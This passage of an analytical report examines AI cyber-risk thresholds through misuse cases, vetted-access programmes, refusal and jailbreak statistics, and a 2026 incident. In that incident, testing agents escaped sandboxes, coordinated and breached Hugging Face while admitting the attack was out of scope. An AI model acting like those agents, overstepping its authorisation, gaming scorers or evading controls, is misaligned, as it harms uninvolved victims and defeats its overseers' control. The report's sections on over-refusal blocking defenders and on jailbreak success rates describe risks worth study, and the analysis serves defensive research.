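The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them because a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous self-spreading exploit would score zero on intent, and multiplying would make the total zero even though the model had helped a lot.

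Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), and the number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor predictor. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, partly because Anthropic's score gives more weight to such activities. The data is better evidence of which stages attackers use Claude for than of how much damage they did.

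The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from about 34% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures may not represent everyone who misuses Claude.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

A recorded attack can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a failed or modest attack doesn't show that the model can't do more. Thresholds apply to models, so assessors also need to separate what the model did from what its user already knew.

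Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large-scale data extortion operation in which an attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's later account, the attacker began from already compromised remote-access connections, and people directed the operation closely. The theft harmed confidentiality. Under OpenAI's 2023 levels, the case would probably rate Medium, because the model made a human-led operation more productive. Under the 2025 wording, the rating depends on whether the productivity gain was large enough to remove a bottleneck.

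The same report covered a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. This looks like clear capability uplift, since he apparently could not have written it himself. Ransomware mainly harms integrity and availability, and each sale equips another potential attacker. But ransomware is a familiar kind of program, and writing it does not require finding a new vulnerability, so the case would not meet Amazon's threshold. It also does not by itself show the automation in OpenAI's High examples.

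The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) involved much more automation. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it identified as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

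The human attackers chose the targets, and Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The attackers approved the main transitions, such as starting exploitation, using stolen passwords and making the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing it. The campaign mainly harmed confidentiality, though Claude also harmed the integrity of the victim's system by creating a hidden user account.

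Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. If human time had been the only limit, one operator could have run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes made up findings, such as passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery.

The percentage is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which measure activity better than difficulty. Ten thousand routine requests may matter less than one good choice of target. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security experts were sceptical of the figure. Anthropic also couldn't see what the attackers did with tools other than Claude.

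The campaign would probably have fallen short of OpenAI's 2023 High level, because people intervened at several points. It is closer to the 2025 threshold, which covers automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets but does not rule out human approval. The main doubts are whether the organisations the attackers entered were reasonably hardened, and whether a handful of successes in about thirty attempts is reliable enough.

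Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100. It used thirty catalogued techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many. It differed from them in that Claude connected the techniques into an operation and decided what to do next. A framework that only counted the kinds of help a model gave would not have captured this difference.

### Attacks reported in 2026

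Anthropic reported several larger operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table describes five of these operations. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

| Attacker | Targets | What the model did | Properties harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces and drone companies in Ukraine and Europe | Ran much of the operation, including phishing and rebuilding malware that defenders had detected | Confidentiality; integrity, through altered network settings |
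| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group | A technology provider, an airline and software companies with many customers | Nearly all the work in one theft of login data | Confidentiality |
| Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including schools, companies and governments | Searched for new flaws around the clock and wrote exploits | Confidentiality |
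| A Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | Tested and attacked websites without supervision, within limits the criminal set | Confidentiality |
| A French-speaking political activist | European parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and ran reconnaissance | Confidentiality; integrity, through hidden programs and corrupted backups |

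The ShinyHunters theft is strong evidence of throughput uplift. In about 34 hours, the attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. These tokens let someone into an account without its password. The attackers also took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software provider. This fits OpenAI's language about removing bottlenecks to scaling. It is less clear that the targets were reasonably hardened, because most of the group's intrusions started with compromised passwords or keys.

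The Chinese-speaking group comes close to Amazon's threshold, which is that a moderately skilled person can find new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Two of its members were computing students, though one had also worked as an intern at a security company. One of the group's automated systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and in their own laboratory the attackers confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product. Amazon would still have to ask what the students could have found with existing tools.

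The Russian spies used AI to speed up a stage that has traditionally favoured defenders. Once a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing it. This group's AI agents checked whether defenders had detected the malware and kept modifying it until it went undetected. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. This counts as both automation and uplift, and it supports a High rating more strongly than help with a single exploit would.

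Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The company also relied partly on the attackers' own claims. For example, the ShinyHunters suspects claimed they could control the charging current of electric cars in customers' homes. If true, the harm would go beyond a loss of confidentiality, but the claim alone is weak evidence.

Other investigators found similar gains in speed and scale. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* covers the security firm CrowdStrike's examination of attacks by four groups between May and August. The campaigns ran automatically for fairly long periods. Two groups had limited expertise but still compromised several targets. Their victims had left ordinary security problems unresolved, and the attacks required no new techniques or unknown flaws. This shows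 that AI can help less skilled attackers, but not that it enables them to defeat hardened targets. The groups used Claude and openly available DeepSeek models, mostly older versions, so withdrawing the newest commercial model would not have stopped them.

NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation that the security firm TrendAI investigated. The 44 agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses and wrote a standard report on each. At least 16 of the organisations were in Japan. This is substantial automation, but the checks alone do not establish that the attackers harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the same article, Nicholas Butts, a policy director at Microsoft, said that criminals were using AI to make ransomware attacks faster and larger. He thought that state hackers' use of AI still fell far short of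 the best human work.

Google's strongest case almost exactly matches the wording of a High example. Business Standard reported that Google had, for the first time, observed an attacker using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities without human intervention. The system studied software updates, developed exploits and could launch them automatically. Other programs on the same server could explore a victim's network and maintain access to it. The operator appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

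Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed. The server is good evidence of what the operator built, but weaker evidence of how often the system worked or which properties it harmed. Several language models were connected to the system, so it is hard to say which of them, if any, would be rated High on its own. The case is further from OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the system worked from published security fixes and so mostly looked for flaws that software makers already knew about, not zero-days.

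## Attack, defence and authorisation

The system Google found on that exposed server could also have been a defender's tool. A company checking whether its own machines are at risk might study the same software updates, build the same exploits and run them against those machines. Testing what a model can do doesn't show who will use it. This overlap between attack and defence is why OpenAI's 2025 definition names both.

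### The same work for both sides

Defenders read the same code as attackers and look for the same mistakes. They also build exploits to find out which suspected flaws are real and serious, because an unverified list is of little use.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. AI agents selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Within 12 hours they had reported 2,308 possible flaws, too many for people to check by hand. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. They then built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user "root" access, meaning full control of the computer. Several exploits used the same flaw, so the final count was 948. An attacker would want those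 exploits too, but OpenAI used them to decide which flaws to report to the kernel's maintainers first.

Even a working exploit needs checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. A maintainer who fixed only the assigned flaw would have left the exploited one unpatched.

Testing a network's security also looks much like the first steps of sabotage. Help Net Security quotes Dragos, an industrial security company that put a model on a mock power plant network and gave it almost no information. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers, then found two zero-days in software that manages protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong.

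A model can be better at defence than at attack, though perhaps not for long. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as mainly a defender's tool.

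### The argument for checking identity

If a developer blocks the techniques that attackers use, it also blocks defenders. The argument for controlling access by identity starts from this problem and runs in four steps:

1. Technique does not separate attack from defence.
2. Authorisation does.
3. A model usually cannot verify authorisation.
4. The developer must therefore check who the user is.

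OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) makes a slightly weaker claim about technique, that defensive and offensive work "often" rely on the same knowledge. The weaker claim is right, because some tasks are clearly offensive, such as writing a ransom note, and others are mainly defensive, such as restoring a backup. A developer can refuse the ransom note and help with the backup without knowing anything about the user. The overlap is greatest in finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through networks, which are also the abilities that most cyber thresholds describe.

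Authorisation distinguishes attack from defence well when someone wants to enter a particular system. A tester hired by a payroll company and a thief may type identical commands, but only the tester has the company's permission. OpenAI has used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to break out of isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. This was a security test because OpenAI owned the computers, and it used the results to patch software and tighten network restrictions. The same actions against another company without its permission would have been a serious intrusion.

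But much security research needs nobody's permission. Anyone may download Linux and study it on their own computer. A researcher who builds a root exploit this way has not attacked anyone, yet the exploit would work on every computer with the same unpatched flaw. Whether this counts as defence depends on what the researcher does next, such as reporting the flaw, selling it or using it. Authorisation therefore doesn't settle whether vulnerability research is attack or defence, even though finding and exploiting zero-days is central to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

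A model also has few ways to check a claim of permission. Anyone can write "I have a contract to test this server", and forging a contract takes little more effort. OpenAI advises customers to list the systems and actions they have authorised and to enforce the list with software permissions. A monitor can then compare what the model does with what the user said it could do. This would catch a model that moved on to another company's server, but not a user who lied about owning a server on the list. In some cases, a developer could ask for stronger proof, for example by having users show that they control a website by placing a code on it.

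Checking a user's identity does not show which networks they are authorised to enter, and a well-qualified tester can still attack a former employer. Identity checks do help indirectly, because the developer can ban a named user or report them to the police, and many criminals would prefer not to give their names.

### Misused credentials and excluded defenders

Verified accounts are valuable to thieves, so OpenAI required individual members of Daybreak, its access programme for defenders, to use hardware security keys from 1 September 2026. Users need this physical device to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests from other companies' software must by default come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These measures make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a dishonest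 member from misusing their own account.

Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes Max Justicz, an executive at a robotics start-up who studies security as a hobby. Justicz said he joined Daybreak's lower tier by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then pointed the general model GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug, and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later it had found a flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and fixed the flaw.

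An attacker with a driving licence might have obtained the same result and kept it secret, which is a good reason for stricter vetting. But a rule that admitted only employees of security companies would have excluded Justicz, and the flaw might remain unfixed.

Vetting can also exclude defenders with more conventional jobs. Many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fernholz reports the complaint that defenders are held back while criminals use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the refusals removed. OpenAI counts only "thousands" of professionals in its programme. Cost is another barrier, since Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploits.

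OpenAI has tried to reduce these costs by backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco use its cyber models on their customers' behalf. Business Standard explains that the models stay with the approved partner, which can check identities, define what a test covers and keep logs. A small water company could then hire a partner without having to pass OpenAI's vetting itself. This is less help to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and has no budget for consultants.

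OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could not rely on any single kind of safeguard, such as restricting knowledge or vetting users. This position is more defensible than the last step of the argument above. A developer can treat a user's identity as one piece of evidence, alongside the declared target, the request and what the model is doing.

### Allowed, dual-use and prohibited requests

OpenAI's published descriptions of its safeguards divide cyber requests into roughly three groups. OpenAI wants its models to help with education and ordinary defence, and to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse. Dual-use requests fall in between, and the answer to them depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI handles these through the two tiers of Daybreak, introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

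Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the "system-level" safeguards, which are filters that screen requests separately from the model. OpenAI recommends it for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, to people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or attacking systems to test them. Applicants to either tier go through identity checks, accept restrictions on use and make legal statements about their work. OpenAI also monitors what they do.

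| Kind of request | Examples | Ordinary user | Vetted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Learning about security, reviewing code, checking a patch | The model helps, though filters sometimes block legitimate work | Blue removes the filters |
| Dual-use | Chaining exploits, bypassing a login, testing a live system | GPT-5.6 Sol usually refuses | Sol still usually refuses in Blue; the newest Red models usually comply |
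| Prohibited | Clear abuse, or help that could severely harm essential services | The model should refuse | Limits remain even in Red |

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard the middle group is to classify. A user asks for the full code of a Mac program that gets around the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can let someone into an account without its password. The user gives no reason. A tester might want the program to show a client what could be stolen from an employee's laptop, but a thief might want it for the theft itself.

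GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Sol refused, both with its usual safeguards and in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model for Red customers, also refused, so OpenAI had changed what it allowed the same class of customer to do between the two versions. It said it had reduced such refusals after security researchers complained. The "dual-use" classification therefore depends partly on whom the developer trusts, and a developer can change it even when the technique stays the same.

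OpenAI moves the line in the other direction for accounts it considers risky, from which Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes the project as offering funding and model access so that people can find critical flaws before attackers do. Restricting the whole model is simpler to enforce, because Anthropic does not have to sort requests from millions of strangers, but people outside the project also lose the model's help with harmless work. OpenAI released Astra widely and restricted only its most advanced cyber uses, so OpenAI depends more on effective refusals and filters.

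### What the refusal figures measure

OpenAI published two sets of figures about these boundaries. A higher number means that the model answers more requests in one set and refuses more in the other.

The first test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, contains requests about chaining exploits, bypassing logins, gaining extra privileges and similar work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
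|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A request counts as "completed" if the model responded to it, whether or not the exploit worked. The 95% figure is therefore evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with these requests, but little evidence of its skill. OpenAI trained it partly to refuse less, so a large rise was expected.

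Removing the filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own training must account for nearly all of its refusals on these requests. A defender who joins Blue to build exploits will gain almost nothing, at least with Sol. Blue may still make a large difference to code review or incident response, which this test does not cover.

The second test, mentioned earlier, uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, so Sol let through requests at almost five times Astra's rate.

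An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This gives the attacker a 59% chance against Astra and, by the same method, more than 99% against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI may ban a user who keeps trying. OpenAI presents the 91.5% as an improvement in the model's own refusals, and its filters and later investigations could stop some of what the model lets through. The calculation still shows why a refusal rate above 90% does not mean that the model stops 90% of attackers.

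Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's own tests of its models. OpenAI chose the requests and decided what counted as an answer. Neither test measures how often the tiers block real defenders or how often they help real attackers, and both rates are needed to judge whether the tiers work.

### Whether defence offsets attack

Restricted access makes sense if defenders can use the extra time to fix flaws. Each fix stops all attackers from using that flaw on the computers that install it, including attackers who would never have passed an identity check. The benefit depends on how much defenders fix before attackers have similar tools.

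Firefox provides some of the best evidence for the defenders. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated the 81 previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found as high severity, so OpenAI was not alone in judging them serious. Accounts differ on how many Mozilla has fixed. CNA reported on the day of the announcement that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and Help Net Security wrote a day later that it had fixed many of them. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reported that Mozilla had patched them all.

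An earlier Firefox fix may have stopped attacks that were already prepared. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards people for breaking into popular software, Mozilla fixed a flaw found with GPT-5.5. Entrants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that they had been relying on the same flaw, but doesn't prove it.

Yet the 81 flaws are also bad news, because less scrutinised software probably contains many more. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, called Firefox one of the world's most hardened and scrutinised programs at the start of 2026. Several generations of AI models had examined it since, and a new model still found 81 serious flaws.

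The Linux results show how far repair can lag behind discovery. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* could give the impression that the work was finished. A proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it. When OpenAI finished its scan and manual analysis after ten days, the position was as follows:

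| Status after ten days | Flaws | Share of 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Patched in the main version of Linux | 61 | 6% |
| Patch waiting to go in | 43 | 5% |
| Reported and under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
| None of these | 545 | 57% |

The last row assumes that the other three do not overlap. The 61 repairs may not all have resulted from OpenAI's work, because other people were finding some of the same flaws at the same time. That is encouraging if those people were defenders, but attackers can find the same flaws. OpenAI has since sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, and it began with the most serious flaws, as the Linux community suggested.

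There were good reasons for the delay. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before they contact a maintainer, and skipping this step would be hard to justify after the 20 mistaken exploits. Maintainers then have to check the patch themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many of them already receive more reports but have no more time to deal with them. In the programme of that name, security engineers take on part of this work by reviewing findings and helping to write fixes. LWN gave a similar warning about Project Glasswing, saying that money alone would not be enough and that more reports mean more work for overburdened kernel maintainers.

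A simple calculation shows how much the speed of repair matters. If flaws arrive at a steady rate, then:

flaws awaiting repair = new flaws per month × average months to repair

ENTER.CO's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* cites Google figures showing that public disclosures of vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If the average repair took two months, the backlog would be about 10,000 flaws at January's rate and about 21,500 at August's. To keep it at 10,000, defenders would have to cut the average repair time to just under one month. Many disclosed flaws are minor, so the backlog overstates the danger, but finding flaws faster helps only if people also fix them faster.

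There are signs that they can. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true". But ITPro reported Google's warning that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit had followed a similar upward trend to disclosures.

Attackers' costs are falling too. OpenAI paid $1,213,430 for its October run, or $1,279 for each of the 948 exploits. ENTER.CO reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. On those figures, the cost per exploit fell by almost 60% in three months. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* describes how researchers pointed a language model at the kernel for "about an hour" and then developed a root exploit that worked across different versions of Linux.

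Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because they can study it to find the flaw. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI expects even less capable models may be able to build exploits for disclosed flaws within a few years. Keeping the strongest models away from criminals would then do little to protect unpatched computers. OpenAI advises those facing well-resourced attackers to treat any ordinary account on an unpatched system as if it already had root access.

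The balance between attack and defence is therefore likely to differ between systems. A browser that updates itself overnight benefits from almost every flaw that defenders find. A factory that can install updates only during its yearly shutdown may be in more danger for up to eleven months after a flaw is disclosed than it was before. The evidence from Firefox supports the claim that AI can favour defenders where fixes are installed quickly. It gives much less support to Google DeepMind's hope that automated defences will limit the harm from a stolen model, because the thief could attack systems that are slow to update.

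## Cyberattacks by a model that no user asked for

Vetting users helps only against attacks that a user wants. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Frameworks can treat such an attack as a cyber risk, a failure to control the model, or both.

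### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent received a target program and had to use one particular flaw in it to obtain a hidden string. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions clearly allowed only this flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

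Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident (2026) that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. From 8 July, the agents exploited flaws in a shared OpenAI server to reach the internet, then used login details they found online and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's live service between 11 and 13 July.

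| Whose systems | What the agents did | Properties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and altered a private repository | Confidentiality and integrity |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took control of the customer's rented workspace and launched attacks from it | Integrity |
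| A user of a storage service that OpenAI did not name | Used the account to store attack tools and stolen login details | Integrity |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to research systems, and overloaded a shared server until it failed on 4 July | All three |

OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. Modal said the agents had compromised only the customer's workspace, not its platform.

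METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Contact with other agents seems to have made joining much more likely, since over 90% of the 533 agents that were using the board well before the attack took part in it.

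In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. At least one agent refused to take part. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

OpenAI concluded that the agents attacked because they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thought most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden strings, but they expected the scorer to reject any string obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Neither account says the agents set out to harm Hugging Face, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune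 (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that the model may have described the agents too charitably. They were not asked to assess the extent of the damage, so the evidence for the table above comes mainly from OpenAI.

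### Whether this was "use of the model"

Most of OpenAI's 2023 definition fits the incident. The agents exploited weaknesses in the victims' computer systems and compromised their confidentiality and integrity. The phrase "use of the model" is harder to apply because no user asked for the attack.

The phrase also fits on a literal reading. OpenAI's staff were using the models for cyber-exploitation, since that is what ExploitGym tests. The definition does not require the user to choose the victim or intend harm.

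But what something is used "for" normally depends on the user's purpose. If a company hires a locksmith to test its doors and he burgles the house next door, the company has not used him for burglary. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to exploit test programs, but the agents exploited Hugging Face instead.

The second reading is probably closer to what OpenAI meant in 2023, because the framework had a separate category, model autonomy, for a model's own attempts to break out. On either reading, the harm was far below the catastrophic level the framework was meant to address.

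The 2025 definition largely avoids this problem because it describes an ability, which a model can demonstrate whether or not anyone asked for the attack. OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents could attack "hardened production environments" and that sophisticated operations no longer needed continuous human direction. These conclusions are close to the wording of the Critical threshold, yet OpenAI later called Astra its first Critical model.

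One possible explanation is that the threshold describes what "a model" can do, whereas this attack involved hundreds of agents that shared their discoveries. METR believed the group had achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The framework does not specify whether evaluators should judge one agent or a large group. A criminal who can afford to run one agent can often afford several, so testing a single agent may understate the danger.

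### Other incidents in 2026

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. A configuration mistake by an outside testing company had given the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

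The Decoder also reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack targets outside its task. The company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added surrounding security systems as bait that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

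Astra's result of zero is good evidence of how the model responds to one kind of temptation, but not of how it behaves in general. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming tool, Astra still received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

### Where OpenAI's documents put such attacks

OpenAI's 2025 framework already connected hacking ability with loss of control when it warned about models that get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is also the only category in which a High rating requires safeguards against misalignment.

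OpenAI limited that requirement to "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include testing. Running tens of thousands of agents is large-scale, but only a few staff used the research model, and they used it for research. A strict reader could conclude that the requirement did not apply to the activity that led to the attack.

The 2025 framework also has a research category for models that might survive, acquire resources and commit crimes by themselves. The category applies whether the model acts on instructions or "at its own initiative", but only if it does not rely on abilities from the tracked categories. Hacking is one of those abilities, so if a model stole money by hacking into a bank, the theft would seem to belong under cybersecurity even if nobody had ordered it.

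The governance framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, about six weeks before the attack, suggests instead that the Hugging Face incident belongs under loss of control. It describes cyber offence as "enabling" attacks, which suggests that somebody else carries them out. Loss of control covers a model that evades its developer's or user's controls, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the incident, the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, and copying private data might also count as theft.

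The separation is incomplete, though. "Self-directed campaign orchestration" is an example in the highest cyber tier, so the same ability still counts towards a model's cyber rating. Google DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment in a similar way.

In September 2026, OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm when it explained Astra's safeguards. Malicious people could use the model to develop exploits or carry out attacks, or the model could take unauthorised actions, with or without a malicious user. OpenAI applied the second pathway to internal development as well as to release, which removes the doubt about testing, at least for models like Astra. Two days later, OpenAI described its protections as covering harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". Both statements treat the harm as one risk with two causes, but neither is part of the framework.

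### The case for one category

A model that breaks into a company on its own initiative uses the same skills as one that a criminal directs. Testing whether a model can exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems therefore helps evaluators assess both risks, and repeating the test for each would be wasteful.

An attack that no user asked for also leaves the victim in much the same position as a criminal attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had already reported the intrusion to the police but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to shut the intruder out and replace its stolen passwords.

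Separate categories can also leave gaps. Suppose an agent tidying up a supplier's records enters a hospital's network without being told to and crashes its appointment system. This is not clearly cyber offence under OpenAI's governance framework, because no malicious person was involved, and it is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. It would count as loss of control if the agent had evaded somebody's controls, but perhaps nobody had set any. A category that covered all unauthorised damage to computer systems would include it.

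The main objection is that the risk of an unauthorised attack depends on a model's tendency to attack as well as its ability. OpenAI considers Astra a far better hacker than Sol, but Sol was the one that misbehaved in OpenAI's bait test. Some unauthorised damage also takes very little skill. An agent that already has a company's administrator password can delete the company's database without exploiting a vulnerability.

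A single category could address this objection if it measured both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Developers would then need to rewrite their current cyber thresholds, because these describe only what a model can do.

### The case for two categories

The causes differ from those of an attack by a criminal, who decides to attack someone and may be deterred by the threat of prison. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack on a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

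The programmer Willison (2026) classifies such events as "accidental cyberattacks". The term fits OpenAI's role well, since the company did not intend the attack, but it fits the agents' actions less well because many of them continued after recognising that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI called those actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

An attack can also have both causes. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 25 had joined partly because another agent assigned them the work. A criminal could post such an assignment, and the attack would then spread through agents whose users had not asked for it.

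A better argument for separation is that the safeguards differ. Identity checks and bans would not have helped in July, because OpenAI's testers were legitimate users. The company needed stronger isolation, tasks that agents could solve, closer monitoring, and models that stop at the limits of their permission. OpenAI had previously mainly monitored models in internal use and its most advanced training runs, not every run in which a model used tools.

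OpenAI's findings also count against this argument, because some safeguards work against both dangers. The filters OpenAI uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In early experiments, the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems, in some cases more than a hundredfold.

Separate protection is still needed despite both findings. OpenAI could not have measured the models' full ability with the filters on, because the filters would have blocked the exploits it wanted the agents to write. A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but if a model originally attacked surrounding systems in 50% of difficult tasks, it would still attack them in 0.5%, or 50 of every 10,000.

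Responsibility also differs. A criminal who misuses a model is usually the main person to blame, but in July OpenAI had chosen the tasks, switched off the filters and built the sandbox. It had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a shared server to communicate, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

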